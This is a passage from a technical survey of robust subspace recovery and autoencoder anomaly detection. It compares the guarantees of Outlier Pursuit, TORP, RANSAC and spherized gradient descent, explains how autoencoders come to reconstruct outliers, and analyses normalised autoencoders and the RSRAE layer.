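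Maunu and Lerman believe that this is why the guarantees of fast methods require a ratio proportional to $d$. The argument supports this but does not prove it. Outliers on a single line are easy to spot, and the hard instances arrange their points more intricately within the $d+1$ dimensions. Hardt and Moitra describe such instances as far from what one would expect in real data.

### Four guarantees compared

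Outlier Pursuit, the method of Xu and colleagues, puts the data points in the columns of a matrix $M$ and splits it into two parts by solving

$$\min_{L,C}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\sum_i\|c_i\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad M=L+C,$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th column of $C$. The first term is the sum of the singular values of $L$, which is small when the columns of $L$ share a low-dimensional subspace. The second term is the sum of the column lengths of $C$, which favours a $C$ with few non-zero columns. Those columns mark the outliers, and the columns of $L$ span the recovered subspace. Like REAPER's, the problem is convex. The analyst needs an upper bound on the number of outliers to set $\lambda$, but does not need to know $d$.

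TORP (Thresholding based Outlier Robust PCA), a 2017 method by Cherapanamjeri, Jain and Netrapalli, alternates between fitting a PCA subspace and rejecting points that lie far from the subspace or have too much influence on one of its directions. It runs faster than Outlier Pursuit but requires the percentage of outliers as an input.

RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, dates from 1981 and is the simplest of the four. It draws random points until they span a $d$-dimensional subspace, then counts how many data points lie on that subspace or within a small angle of it. If the count exceeds half the number of points, RANSAC returns the subspace. Otherwise it tries again, up to a set number of times, and returns the best subspace it found.

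The guarantees for Outlier Pursuit and TORP depend on the incoherence $\mu$ of the inliers, which is the largest influence any single inlier has on the inliers' principal directions, divided by the average influence. It equals 1 if all inliers have the same influence and reaches $N_{\text{in}}/d$ if one inlier alone accounts for a direction. The guarantee for spherized gradient descent depends instead on the spherical condition number $\kappa$. The third column of the table assumes the best case, $\mu=\kappa=1$.

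| Method | Inlier-to-outlier ratio required | Outliers tolerated at $d=10$ | Inliers must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Pursuit | $121\mu d/9$ | 0.7% | incoherent (small $\mu$) |
| TORP | $128\mu^2d-1$ | 0.08% | incoherent (small $\mu$) |
| Spherized gradient descent | $\sqrt3\,d\kappa$ | 5.5% | evenly spread (small $\kappa$) |
| RANSAC | $cd$ | 9.1% if $c=1$ | in general position |

At $d=10$, the first three ratios are about 134, 1,279 and 17. Proofs guarantee success at these levels, but a method may keep working well beyond its guarantee. The figures also assume noiseless inliers. For noisy inliers, Xu and colleagues prove approximate recovery only above a ratio of $1024\mu d/9$, which lowers Outlier Pursuit's tolerance at $d=10$ to 0.09%.

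The example with ten axes limits how much these guarantees can improve. Inliers divided equally among the axes have $\mu=\kappa=1$, and the true subspace becomes ambiguous when the ratio of inliers to outliers is $d$. So no guarantee that depends only on $d$ and either $\mu$ or $\kappa$ can require a ratio lower than $d$. Spherized gradient descent is within a factor of 1.7 of that limit, Outlier Pursuit within 13 and TORP within 128. The lopsided example, where two outliers were enough, doesn't contradict Outlier Pursuit's bound because $\mu$ takes its largest possible value there, but it does show that the limit depends on more than $d$.

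Maunu and Lerman argue that $\kappa$ is often the better measure. When the inliers are spread evenly in all directions within their subspace, $\kappa$ stays bounded as the data set grows, while $\mu$ can grow with the logarithm of the number of points. The guarantee for spherized gradient descent also improves when the outliers are scattered at random, while the guarantees for the other three methods do not.

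### What RANSAC costs

RANSAC has no fixed limit on the share of outliers it can tolerate, because it can handle more outliers by making more draws. A draw of $d$ points succeeds only if all of them are inliers. If inliers make up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the expected number of draws is about $\alpha^{-d}$. With 60% inliers, that is about 165 draws at $d=10$ but about $10^{11}$ at $d=50$. RandomizedFind avoids this growth when the outliers are in general position. With 75% inliers and a 50-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, RANSAC needs about 1.8 million draws, while almost any sample of 100 points contains the 51 inliers that RandomizedFind needs.

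If the ratio of inliers to outliers grows in proportion to $d$, the expected number of draws RANSAC needs barely changes as $d$ increases. At a ratio of exactly $d$, it is $(1+1/d)^d$, which never exceeds 2.72. At a ratio of $d/\ln d$, it is roughly $d$. Maunu and Lerman conclude that RANSAC runs in polynomial time at a ratio of $cd$, even if $c$ shrinks as fast as the inverse of a power of $\log d$. They assume that the inliers are in general position and that $d^2$ is much smaller than the number of inliers.

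They also say that RANSAC works right up to the identifiability limit if given enough time, but near that limit the rule of stopping once a subspace holds half the data needs a small correction. With 1,000 points, $d=10$ and 492 outliers on one line, a subspace through that line and nine inliers holds 501 points, so RANSAC may stop at the wrong subspace. The correction is to complete all the draws and return the subspace with the most points.

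A ratio of $d/\log d$ falls in the range below $d$, where the hardness results suggest that fast recovery should be impossible. Khachiyan's theorem applies to a share of $(1-\varepsilon)\,d/(d+1)$ with $\varepsilon$ fixed. At a ratio of $d/\log d$, the corresponding $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows, so the theorem and the RANSAC result do not contradict each other in the limit. Maunu and Lerman still see a gap for finite $d$ and leave an exact reconciliation open. RANSAC's assumption of general position may explain part of the gap, since the hard instances need not satisfy it. Intermediate ratios are also unresolved. At a ratio of $\sqrt d$, RANSAC needs roughly $e^{\sqrt d}$ draws, which is more than polynomial, but Khachiyan's theorem does not rule out a faster method.

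Chen, Ma and Fattahi (2025), in *RANSAC Revisited*, tested outliers that share a small subspace. They generated 500 points in 100 dimensions, with inliers in a ten-dimensional subspace. The outliers lay in a two-dimensional subspace at right angles to it and had ten times the inliers' variance in each direction. As the proportion of outliers rose, Tyler's M-estimator, Fast Median Subspace, RandomizedFind and geodesic gradient descent without normalisation all failed rapidly, while RANSAC was much more stable.

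They also found that RANSAC failed badly when they overstated the subspace dimension by one, and that small Gaussian noise degraded its results considerably. With 20% outliers, raising the subspace dimension from 10 to 40 made RANSAC about 1,000 times slower, close to the factor of 800 that $\alpha^{-d}$ predicts.

The two-stage replacement, RANSAC+, doesn't need to know the dimension of the true subspace. The first stage takes the span of two random points and keeps doubling the number of points until at least half of the remaining data lies close to the span. This span approximately contains the true subspace, and in tests its dimension was at most 1.91 times that of the true subspace. The second stage projects all the data onto this span, draws many batches and compares their singular values. A batch of inliers has almost no spread outside the true subspace, which reveals the subspace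 and its dimension.

The projection reduces the running time from order $NDd\,e^d$ to order $NDd+Dd^2+d^3e^d$. The exponential factor remains, but it no longer multiplies the size of the data set. The theorem for the first stage assumes that at most 10% of the points are corrupt, that the inliers come from a well-spread random distribution, and that the analyst can estimate the noise level.

### Relaxing the goal or restricting the outliers

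Methods can tolerate more outliers if they do not have to return the exact subspace. Maunu and Lerman list one such method, resilience recovery, which works at an inlier-to-outlier ratio of 2, when a third of the data is corrupt. But it returns an approximate subspace whose dimension can be as high as $15d$.

Gao and colleagues make a similar trade and need no assumption about how either the inliers or the outliers are arranged. They look for a small confidence ellipsoid, meaning an ellipsoid that contains most of the data. If most points lie near a subspace, a small ellipsoid around them must be long in the directions of the subspace and thin in the others. The algorithm works as follows:

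1. Scale every point to length 1 and add a tiny amount of random noise, which stops the ellipsoid from becoming completely flat.
2. Compute the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the remaining points. The calculation also gives each point a weight, which is positive only for points on the ellipsoid's surface.
3. Delete each point with a probability equal to its weight, and repeat step 2.
4. After a set number of rounds, return the span of the ellipsoid's long axes.

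The deletions remove many of the outliers if the outliers have much of the weight. If they have little, the ellipsoid is already almost as small as one fitted to the inliers alone.

For a parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the theorem shows that if a subspace of dimension $(1-8\gamma)D$ fits all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the points, the algorithm finds a subspace of dimension at most $(1-\gamma)D$ that fits all but a constant multiple of $\alpha/\gamma$ of the points. Gao and colleagues know of no earlier polynomial-time guarantee for worst-case data.

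However, the guarantee is weak for anomaly detection. With $D=100$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the true subspace has 20 dimensions, but the returned one may have 90. If it does, a typical random point of length 1 has a reconstruction error of only about 0.3, and planted outliers may lie inside the returned subspace and have an error of 0. The theorem also requires inliers to be within $0.1^{40}$ of the true subspace to guarantee that they are within 0.1 of the returned one.

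The same paper shows that, for subspaces with less than a tenth of the full dimension, matching the best possible coverage remains Small-Set-Expansion hard even if the algorithm may return a subspace with twice as many dimensions.

*Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (Li, Li and Yao, 2026) still aims to find the true principal components but restricts the outliers. It assumes that they come from a population with the same covariance as the other samples but a mean shifted in a random direction independent of the data. In high dimensions, such a direction is almost at right angles to any given principal component, typically to within about two degrees in 900 dimensions. The shift therefore adds a large eigenvalue and leaves the true components nearly unchanged, though it may lower their ranking.

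The method tests which components are genuine by shifting some or all of the data by another random vector, the "knockoff mean", and running PCA again. Eigenvalues that come from a shifted mean change noticeably, while genuine ones change only by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the method keeps the components whose eigenvalues barely change. This takes little more computation than two runs of PCA.

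In simulations with 1,000 points in 900 dimensions, the first component the method found had an average alignment above 95% with the true one. Tyler's M-estimator, L1-norm PCA and several other methods did little better than a random direction. The method's advantage depends on high dimension. With ten times as many points as dimensions, it performed poorly when few samples were shifted, but recovered the component perfectly once at least 25% were.

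An attacker has no reason to choose a random direction. A shift partly along a true component and partly perpendicular to it would tilt that component, leaving the eigenvalue test with no unchanged component to keep. Li and colleagues describe a general solution for arbitrary contamination as an open problem.

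## Why autoencoders reconstruct outliers even with a robust loss

Every guarantee so far relies on a subspace of fixed dimension usually being unable to contain all the data. To fit the outliers, the subspace has to move away from the inliers, and a robust loss penalizes that move heavily. A nonlinear autoencoder can often fit both groups at once. Reconstructing the outliers then adds no error on the inliers, so using a robust loss does not change the best fit.

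### When every training error is zero

Take the 100 inliers at (±1, 0) and the outlier at (0, 11) again. Minimising absolute error kept the fitted line horizontal, with a total error of 11. Now suppose an autoencoder uses a point's horizontal coordinate $t$ as its latent code and decodes it as

$$(t,\ 11-11|t|).$$

The outputs trace an upside-down V, with its tip at the outlier and its legs passing through the two groups of inliers, so all 101 points score 0. The decoder needs only two hidden units to produce this shape. Both are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

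If a network can reconstruct every training point exactly, its lowest total error is 0 whether or not the distances are squared. The same is true of any loss that is zero for a perfect copy and positive for anything else. All such losses therefore have the same best fits, and all of those fits reconstruct the outliers exactly. A linear autoencoder with a $d$-dimensional code can reach zero error only if the data, including the outliers, span at most $d$ dimensions. Otherwise some error remains, and the loss determines how it is distributed among the points.

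New points also get the wrong scores. A point at (0.5, 0), on the inliers' line, scores 5.5, while an anomaly at (0.5, 5.5) scores 0.

Shortening the latent code doesn't rule this out. In theory, one number could be enough, because a very powerful encoder could give each training example its own code (*Deep Learning*, chapter "Autoencoders"). In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 photographs until the loss was below $10^{-8}$. Another of their networks, trained on 2,000 handwritten digits, could reproduce digits outside its training set almost exactly, which would make its reconstruction error useless as an anomaly score.

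They studied memory rather than anomaly detection, and note that autoencoders with too few parameters can't fit their training data exactly. In those networks, and in any network whose training stops early, some error remains and the loss can still affect which points the network reconstructs well.

### How the outliers' error falls during training

Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, tracked reconstruction errors through a long training run. Their training set, drawn from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, was 95% zeros, the normal class, and 5% twos. The encoder and decoder each had two layers of 1,000 units, and the latent code had 32 numbers.

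At first the error on the zeros fell much faster than the error on the twos. After a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the error on the twos fell faster. The network took more than 4,000 epochs to converge, and by then it restored both digits equally well.

Their likely explanation is that the zeros dominate early training because there are so many of them. Once the network reconstructs the zeros well, their gradients become small, while the twos still have large errors and so large gradients. For example, suppose 95 normal images each have an error of 1 and five outliers each have an error of 20. Under squared error, each image pulls on the network's output in proportion to its error, so the outliers' combined pull of 100 exceeds the normal images' 95.

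Under absolute error, every image has equal influence on training until the network reconstructs it exactly, so the normal images outweigh the outliers 95 to 5. This should delay the learning of the outliers. But an outlier's influence doesn't weaken as its error shrinks, as it would under squared error, and a network with spare capacity can fit the outlier without reconstructing the inliers any worse. In the linear case, the line stayed in place because moving it toward the outliers increased the inliers' error.

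Stopping training early does not fully solve the problem. After 100 or 1,000 iterations, Beggel and colleagues' network reconstructed images of zeros better than images of twos, but it still reconstructed the zeros inaccurately. A smaller network has a similar drawback. Its larger errors on normal images raise the alarm threshold, so it misses anomalies.

However, most of the detector's mistakes were false alarms. The threshold was the 90th percentile of the training errors, so only about a tenth of the training zeros could exceed it. As training continued, a much larger share of the test zeros exceeded it, because the network restored new zeros less well than the ones it had trained on. This is ordinary overfitting, and it would happen without any twos in the data.

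The results at lower contamination support this reading. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies a detector catches and the share of normal images it passes. It was 0.69 with 1% twos in the training set and 0.68 with 0.1%, which is only about six images. The figures were the same against digits that were absent from training. If learning to restore twos had been the main problem, the detector should have done better with fewer of them, or against other digits. The experiment clearly shows that the outliers' error falls, but it is weaker evidence of how much contamination itself damages detection.

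Beggel and colleagues responded by rejecting suspected outliers during training. However, outliers are hard to identify from reconstruction errors alone. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) still warns that the individual loss values of an autoencoder trained on contaminated data may not separate inliers from anomalies.

### Failures with clean training data

Removing every outlier from the training set would not make reconstruction error reliable either. Bouman and Heskes assume clean training data and show that an autoencoder may still accurately reconstruct points far from all of the training data.

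In the two-sensor example, PCA gave a reading of (300, 300) a score of 0 because it lay on the fitted line. A fully trained linear autoencoder has the same weakness. Bias terms (constants that each layer adds to its output) don't help, because at the optimum they only subtract the mean and add it back.

For nonlinear networks, they give a construction instead of a general proof. Suppose all the normal points lie on the diagonal of a plane, at (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the encoder is a single ReLU unit that is active for all of them. The unit then behaves like a linear one. It stays active beyond the last training point, so the network also reconstructs an outlier at (300, 300) perfectly.

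Larger ReLU networks tend to behave similarly. Beyond the edge of the data, units may stop switching on or off, so the network is linear from there on. In the upside-down V, the legs continue forever, so a reading at (100, −1089) scores 0. Bouman and Heskes add that the encoder and decoder may not match perfectly that far from the data, so the region of low error need not extend to infinity.

#### Two-dimensional data

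They then trained small autoencoders with one-number codes on three kinds of two-dimensional synthetic data: one cluster of 100 points, two clusters of 100 points each, and a noisy parabola. They looked for areas where the mean squared error was below 0.1.

With ReLU units, autoencoders trained on the single cluster or the parabola had areas of low reconstruction error far outside the data. For the single cluster, the error there was lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. With two clusters, an area of low error appeared in the gap between them.

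Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did better. On the single cluster, the region of low error ended where the data ended. On two clusters, a band of low error still crossed the gap between them, and points in it had lower error than many, but not all, normal points. Bouman and Heskes conclude that smooth units like these are safer for anomaly detection but harder to train in deep networks.

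#### Images

The image experiment again used MNIST, with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits. The network was convolutional (its layers apply small filters across the image), and its code had two numbers. The short code was meant to rule out a known failure in which a network with too much capacity copies its input.

A two-number code also makes the search easy. They went through a grid of codes, decoded each one into an artificial image, and passed that image through the autoencoder to measure its error. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as much. With a network trained on zeros and ones, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a training image was 1.61.

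The effect varied with the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and a low-error region sometimes vanished in one epoch and returned in the next. One such region contained only diagonal 1s, which are unusual but normal. The search also used images generated by the decoder and selected them for their low error. These images prove that badly missed anomalies exist, and an attacker could look for them in the same way, but they don't show how often an ordinary anomaly will fall in such a region.

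Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt the same network and tested it on the seven remaining digits as anomalies. Its AUC was 0.866, so it ranked most ordinary anomalies correctly despite the blind spots. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUC to 0.893. With the longer code, the network reconstructed the digit 1 well even though it had never appeared in training, but reconstructed the digit 8 with a large error.

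They attribute this to training, which lowers the error on normal data but doesn't limit what else the network reconstructs. Suppose normal data lies on two lines, the first and second axes of a three-dimensional space. A linear map that reconstructs both lines exactly must also reconstruct the whole plane containing them, including (5, 5, 0), which is on neither line. Limiting the code to one number would prevent this, but the map would then fail to reconstruct some normal points. Only a nonlinear network can reconstruct the two lines and nothing else, and the usual loss doesn't penalize it for reconstructing other points too.

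Yamaç and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss. They take a normal image $s$, disturb it to get $\tilde s$, and call the network's output for the disturbed image $\hat s$. With $d$ measuring distance, the added term is

$$d(\hat s,s)+\max\{0,\ \alpha\,d(\tilde s,s)-d(\hat s,\tilde s)\}.$$

The first part pulls the output towards the clean image, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed one by a margin that grows with the disturbance. On MNIST this raised the AUC only from 0.893 to 0.897. Adding a second autoencoder inside the latent space, along with masking and a sparsity penalty, raised it to 0.929.

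The theory covers only the neighbourhoods of normal data that the disturbances reach. The method also relies on clean training data, because if $s$ is an outlier, the first part trains the network to restore it.

The same paper reports a more extreme failure, in which a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder with a probabilistic latent code) trained on sharp photographs reconstructed blurred ones more accurately than sharp ones. Its average AUC over seven blur tests was 0.133, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Blurred images are simpler than sharp ones, and a network that has learned to reconstruct complicated images may reconstruct simple ones with little error.

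### Changing only the loss

Some researchers have kept the ordinary autoencoder but replaced squared error with a more robust loss. Triepels (2021), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Feature Reconstruction*, introduces a loss that adapts its robustness to the data separately for each feature, and reports that an autoencoder can train robustly with it even when the data contains many anomalies. A network that stops well short of zero error can benefit from a better loss, so this result is consistent with the zero-error argument. The benefit may shrink with a larger network or longer training. Lai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained with squared and absolute error when testing their robust layer.

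A loss from July 2026 goes further and flattens out for large values. Nguyen, Hoang and Huynh (2026), in *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection*, first convert each image into features with a pretrained network, and then train an autoencoder to restore those features. For a feature $f$ and its restored value $\hat f$, the loss is

$$\big(\sigma(kf)-\sigma(k\hat f)\big)^2,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

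The function $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1 and is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. The constant $k$ equals 8 divided by the width of the interval that contains most of the training features, so typical values fall on the steep part of the curve.

Suppose $k=1$ and an outlying feature has the value 10. If the network reconstructs it as 6, the squared error is 16, but the new loss is about 0.000006, so a better reconstruction would barely lower the loss.

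The suppression is weaker than it looks because the slope depends on the restored value, not on the original. If the network restores an outlying feature of 10 as 0, the restored value is still on the steep part of the curve, and the gradient is 0.25. A normal feature of 1 restored as 0 has a gradient of 0.12. The outlying feature's gradient is therefore about twice the normal one's, compared with ten times under squared error. The network can still learn that the feature is large, but the gradient gives it little correction towards the exact value. Nguyen and colleagues also use the squeezed difference as the anomaly score, so an outlying feature of 10 restored as 6 would add very little to the score.

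The loss was tested on two collections of photographs of industrial products. The first column of results is for the same network with ordinary squared error.

| Data set | AUC, squared error | AUC, saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| VisA | 94.4% | 95.3% |

These gains are useful at such high levels, but the training images were all normal. The outliers that the loss suppressed were unusually large feature values within those images, so the results don't show what would happen if the training set included defective products. An attacker could also avoid the flat part of the loss curve by planting images whose features all have ordinary sizes but occur in an abnormal combination.

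### Normalised autoencoders

None of these losses limits the error outside the training data directly. The normalised autoencoder, which Yoon, Noh and Park introduced in 2021, does. "Normalised" has nothing to do with dividing points by their length here. It means that the reconstruction error defines a probability density, which must add up to 1 over the whole space. If $E(x)$ is the reconstruction error of a point $x$, its density is

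$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{\Omega},\qquad \Omega=\int e^{-E(x)}\,dx .$$

Points with low error have high density. Since total probability is fixed, low error in one region leaves less probability elsewhere. An infinite line of zero error, which PCA always produces, would make $\Omega$ infinite, so it is impossible in an unbounded space.

Training maximises the density of the training data. The integral is too hard to compute, but its gradient is not, and the loss becomes

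$$E_+-E_- ,$$

where $E_+$ is the average error on training points and $E_-$ is the average error on points drawn from the model's own density. Lowering this difference reduces the error on the training data and raises it wherever the model currently restores other points well. To draw the points, the algorithm starts from some initial positions and repeatedly moves each one towards lower error, with a little random noise at each step. In effect, it searches for the kind of blind spot that Bouman and Heskes found with a grid, and it does so throughout training.

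#### The Wasserstein version

The CMS Collaboration (2025), which runs one of the large experiments at CERN's collider, tested this idea in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*. The normal data was 47,000 simulated jets (sprays of particles) from top quark decays, each described by eight numbers. The anomalies were simulated jets from a hypothetical form of dark matter.

An ordinary autoencoder failed even though its training data was clean. Its AUC rose at first, then fell to near 0.5 as training continued, which is no better than guessing. Shortening the code from six numbers to as few as two didn't prevent the decline.

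The original normalised autoencoder eventually could reduce its loss only by raising $E_-$, and both errors grew without limit. A modified loss stopped this growth, but after about 4,000 epochs the AUC began to fall while $E_+$ and $E_-$ remained nearly equal. The difference between them did not reveal the problem, because the two averages can agree even when the model accurately reconstructs a large region that contains no training data.

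The CMS Collaboration replaced the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into another. The new loss compares where the model's points lie with where the training points lie, so it can reveal regions that the model reconstructs well despite being far from the training data. Training was stable, and the AUC peaked when the distance reached its minimum, so an analyst can decide when to stop training without seeing any anomalies. The method also worked when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it does not need a short code to keep the network from copying everything.

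Computing the distance took about 90% of the training time. The distance is also hard to estimate in high dimensions. For general distributions in $D$ dimensions, the estimation error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/D}$ with $n$ points, so with eight features, halving the error can take 256 times as many points. The CMS Collaboration suggests an approximation that takes less computation for larger problems.

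#### Why it still needs trustworthy data

A normalised autoencoder learns the distribution of its training data, including any anomalies. The CMS Collaboration lists contamination among the method's possible failures and recommends training on a region of the data known to be free of anomalies. If no such region exists, the collaboration proposes repeatedly keeping only the points with the lowest error, reasoning that anomalies are rare and so still tend to have high errors. It leaves this to future work.

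That reasoning holds for scattered anomalies but fails for a tight cluster. Suppose 95% of the training points spread evenly over a normal region, and an attacker places the other 5% in a region one-hundredth of the size. The planted region is then about five times as dense as the normal one. Error falls as density rises, so a perfectly trained model reconstructs the planted points with lower error than the inliers. Keeping only the points with the lowest error would therefore discard inliers first.

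## The robust subspace recovery layer

A robust loss on an autoencoder's output does little if the network can reconstruct every training point. Lai and colleagues therefore moved the robust fit inside the network. Their autoencoder, RSRAE, adds a linear robust subspace recovery (RSR) layer between the encoder and the decoder, and training fits this layer to the latent codes by least absolute deviations. The encoder is meant to flatten the curved pattern of the normal data so that a method for flat subspaces can find it. No recovery theorem covers the full network, so the support for RSRAE comes from an informal argument about outliers and from experiments.

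### From a data point to its restored copy

A data point $x$ passes through RSRAE in four steps:

1. The encoder maps $x$ to a latent code $z$ of $D$ numbers, where $D$ now stands for the dimension of the latent space.
2. The RSR layer multiplies $z$ by a $d\times D$ matrix $A$, which leaves $d$ numbers.
3. The network divides $Az$ by its length, so that only its direction remains.
4. The decoder maps this direction to a restored copy $\hat x$.

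The anomaly score is the distance between $x$ and $\hat x$, as in any autoencoder. Here, though, the encoder outputs a long vector, and $A$ does the final compression from $D$ dimensions to $d$. In the main experiments, $D$ was 1,152 for raw images and 128 for text, and $d$ was 10.

For example, let $D=3$ and $d=2$, and let $A$ keep the first two coordinates of a latent code and drop the third. Then $A^\top A$ projects the code onto the plane of the first two coordinates.

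| Latent code $z$ | $Az$ | Distance from $z$ to $A^\top Az$ | Decoder's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (30, 40, 0) | (30, 40) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (3, 4, 12) | (3, 4) | 12 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The decoder receives the same input in all three cases, so it returns the same reconstruction. If that reconstruction matches an inlier with the code (3, 4, 0), each of the other two points has a score equal to its distance from that inlier.

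### Three losses and two ways to train

Training uses three losses. The reconstruction loss is the sum of unsquared distances between the data points and their restored copies:

$$L_{\text{AE}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i-\hat x_i\| .$$

The subspace loss is the least-absolute-deviations objective, applied to latent codes instead of data points:

$$L_{\text{sub}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|z_i-A^\top Az_i\| .$$

This is a sum of distances to a subspace only if $A^\top A$ is a projection, which requires the rows of $A$ to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to each other. A penalty holds them close to that:

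$$L_{\text{orth}}=\|AA^\top-I_d\|_F^2 ,$$

where $I_d$ is the $d\times d$ identity matrix. Lai and colleagues prove that the penalty is redundant in theory. If the latent codes span the latent space, any full-rank matrix that minimises $L_{\text{sub}}$ already has perpendicular rows of length 1. They keep the penalty because that minimum is hard to find, and harder still when the reconstruction loss is changing the codes at the same time.

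For each batch of data, RSRAE minimizes the losses in turn. It updates the encoder, $A$ and the decoder to lower $L_{\text{AE}}$, then updates $A$ alone to lower $L_{\text{sub}}$, and $A$ alone again to lower $L_{\text{orth}}$. The analyst therefore has no loss weights to choose, and the two extra updates add little to the training time. The subspace loss moves $A$ towards the subspace near which most codes already lie, but it affects the encoder only indirectly, through the reconstruction loss.

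A variant called RSRAE+ instead minimises a weighted sum,

$$L_{\text{AE}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{sub}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{orth}} ,$$

over all the parameters at once. The encoder now does respond to the subspace loss, but not necessarily by flattening anything. Halving every latent code halves $L_{\text{sub}}$, while normalisation leaves the decoder's input exactly as it was.

### Why outliers should decode badly

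Lai and colleagues argue that the RSR layer works whether or not the outliers' codes lie in the subspace. If the decoder has learned to turn every point of the subspace into something normal, it reconstructs an outlier whose code lies in the subspace as a normal point, so the outlier gets a high anomaly score. An outlier whose code lies off the subspace loses its distinguishing part when $A$ projects it, so it also gets a high score. They expect most outliers to be of this second kind, which is why they think the layer is needed.

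The argument assumes that the decoder has learned to produce only normal outputs, but the reconstruction loss trains it on every point, including outliers. The subspace loss counters this indirectly by pulling $A$ towards directions that most codes share, which leaves fewer of the $d$ directions for details that would help reconstruct a few outliers.

The subspace loss can fall to zero even when the data contain an outlier, because training moves the codes as well as the subspace. Lai and colleagues say it cannot, since a subspace fits only part of the data, and this is true of fixed codes that span more than $d$ dimensions. But take the 100 inliers at (±1, 0) and the outlier at (0, 11), which occupy three distinct positions. An encoder can place these at three different points on a unit circle in the latent space, and $A$ can keep the plane of that circle. The subspace loss and the penalty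 are then zero, normalisation changes nothing, and a decoder can send the three codes back to their original positions. Every loss is zero, and so is the outlier's score. A training run that reached this solution would stop. RSRAE may make such solutions harder to reach, but its losses don't exclude them.

Normalisation also gives less protection in RSRAE than in the linear methods. Those methods normalise the data before fitting the subspace, whereas RSRAE computes its subspace loss on the codes at their full length and normalises only what it passes to the decoder. A single code that is long enough can therefore still make the subspace align with it. Batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate across a batch, limits how long a single code can be but doesn't give all codes the same length.

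The paper's only theorem about robust fitting in a generative network doesn't close this gap either. It concerns a Wasserstein GAN, a network that learns to generate data resembling its training set. If the data is Gaussian and the generator is linear, the best $d$-dimensional imitation is the data's projection onto a subspace that minimises the expected $p$-th power of the distance to the data, where $p\ge1$. But for Gaussian data this is the PCA subspace for every such $p$, so the theorem doesn't show what happens when outliers are present.

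### The original experiments

Lai and colleagues first tested RSRAE in 2019 on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. They placed 1,000 inliers on the roll and drew 500 outliers from a Gaussian centered at the origin with standard deviation 2 in each direction. They set $d=2$ and compared RSRAE with an ordinary autoencoder of the same architecture, trained on squared error. RSRAE reconstructed the inliers on the roll and the outliers far from their original positions. The ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the inliers only near the roll and left many outliers close to their original positions, so its scores separated the two groups less well.

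One third of the points were outliers, but their positions were favourable to the method. The roll's innermost turn is about 4.7 units from its axis, so about 94% of the outliers fell in the hollow centre. An adversary would more likely have put them between the turns or packed them into a second surface as easy to learn as the roll.

The main experiments used three image datasets and two text datasets. In each run, the inliers came from one class and the outliers from the other classes.

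| Data | Inliers per run | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 100 photographs | raw pixels |
| Fashion-MNIST | about 1,000 clothing images | raw pixels |
| Tiny Imagenet | 500 photographs | 256 features from an image network |
| Reuters-21578 | 360 news stories | 26,147 word features |
| 20 Newsgroups | 360 messages | 10,000 word features |

The experiments used 0.1 to 0.9 outliers per inlier, so outliers made up 9% to 47% of the data. These outliers were picked at random from other classes rather than chosen to mislead the network, so the experiments do not show that RSRAE tolerates 47% adversarial outliers.

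RSRAE had the best AUC and average precision in most cases, and its lead was clearest when there were many outliers. The competitors included three older methods without neural networks. One of these, isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags the points that become isolated after few splits. It matched RSRAE on Fashion-MNIST and Tiny Imagenet but did poorly on text. The one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around most of the data, came closest on text but was generally weaker on images. On raw pixels from Tiny Imagenet, every method did badly, though RSRAE came first.

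Lai and colleagues fitted flat subspaces directly to the data using Fast Median Subspace, with and without spherical normalisation. They found neither version effective, because the inliers in these collections do not lie near a flat subspace. The normalised version was often much better, so the lengths of the data vectors affected the results even without an attacker.

RSRAE was also fairly fast for a neural network. A run on Fashion-MNIST with 0.5 outliers per inlier took 34 seconds, compared with 47 to 88 seconds for the other three networks and 1.5 seconds for isolation forest.

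#### What the layer contributes

To isolate the effect of the new losses, Lai and colleagues trained the same architecture, including $A$, on the reconstruction loss alone. Absolute and squared error gave about the same results, and both were clearly worse than RSRAE. The similarity between the two is consistent with the zero-error argument that a flexible network has the same best fits under either loss. RSRAE's better results are also the best evidence for the layer, because the networks differed only in their losses.

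RSRAE+ generally scored between RSRAE and the two simpler versions. It did about as well as RSRAE on 20 Newsgroups, the collection on which Lai and colleagues had chosen its weights, $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.1$. When they tuned the weights separately for each collection, RSRAE+ matched RSRAE on the others too. The results depended more on $\lambda_1$, the weight of the subspace loss, than on $\lambda_2$. Such tuning requires labelled outliers, which an analyst with contaminated data usually doesn't have.

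#### The choice of dimension

Lai and colleagues fixed $d$ at 10 for every dataset in their main experiments, although nothing suggests that a class of photographs and a class of news stories have the same dimension. In a separate test with one outlier for every two inliers, they tried values of $d$ from 1 to 50 and found the results generally stable up to 30. They concluded that the data doesn't lie on a smooth surface of any fixed dimension, and that various short codes work about equally well.

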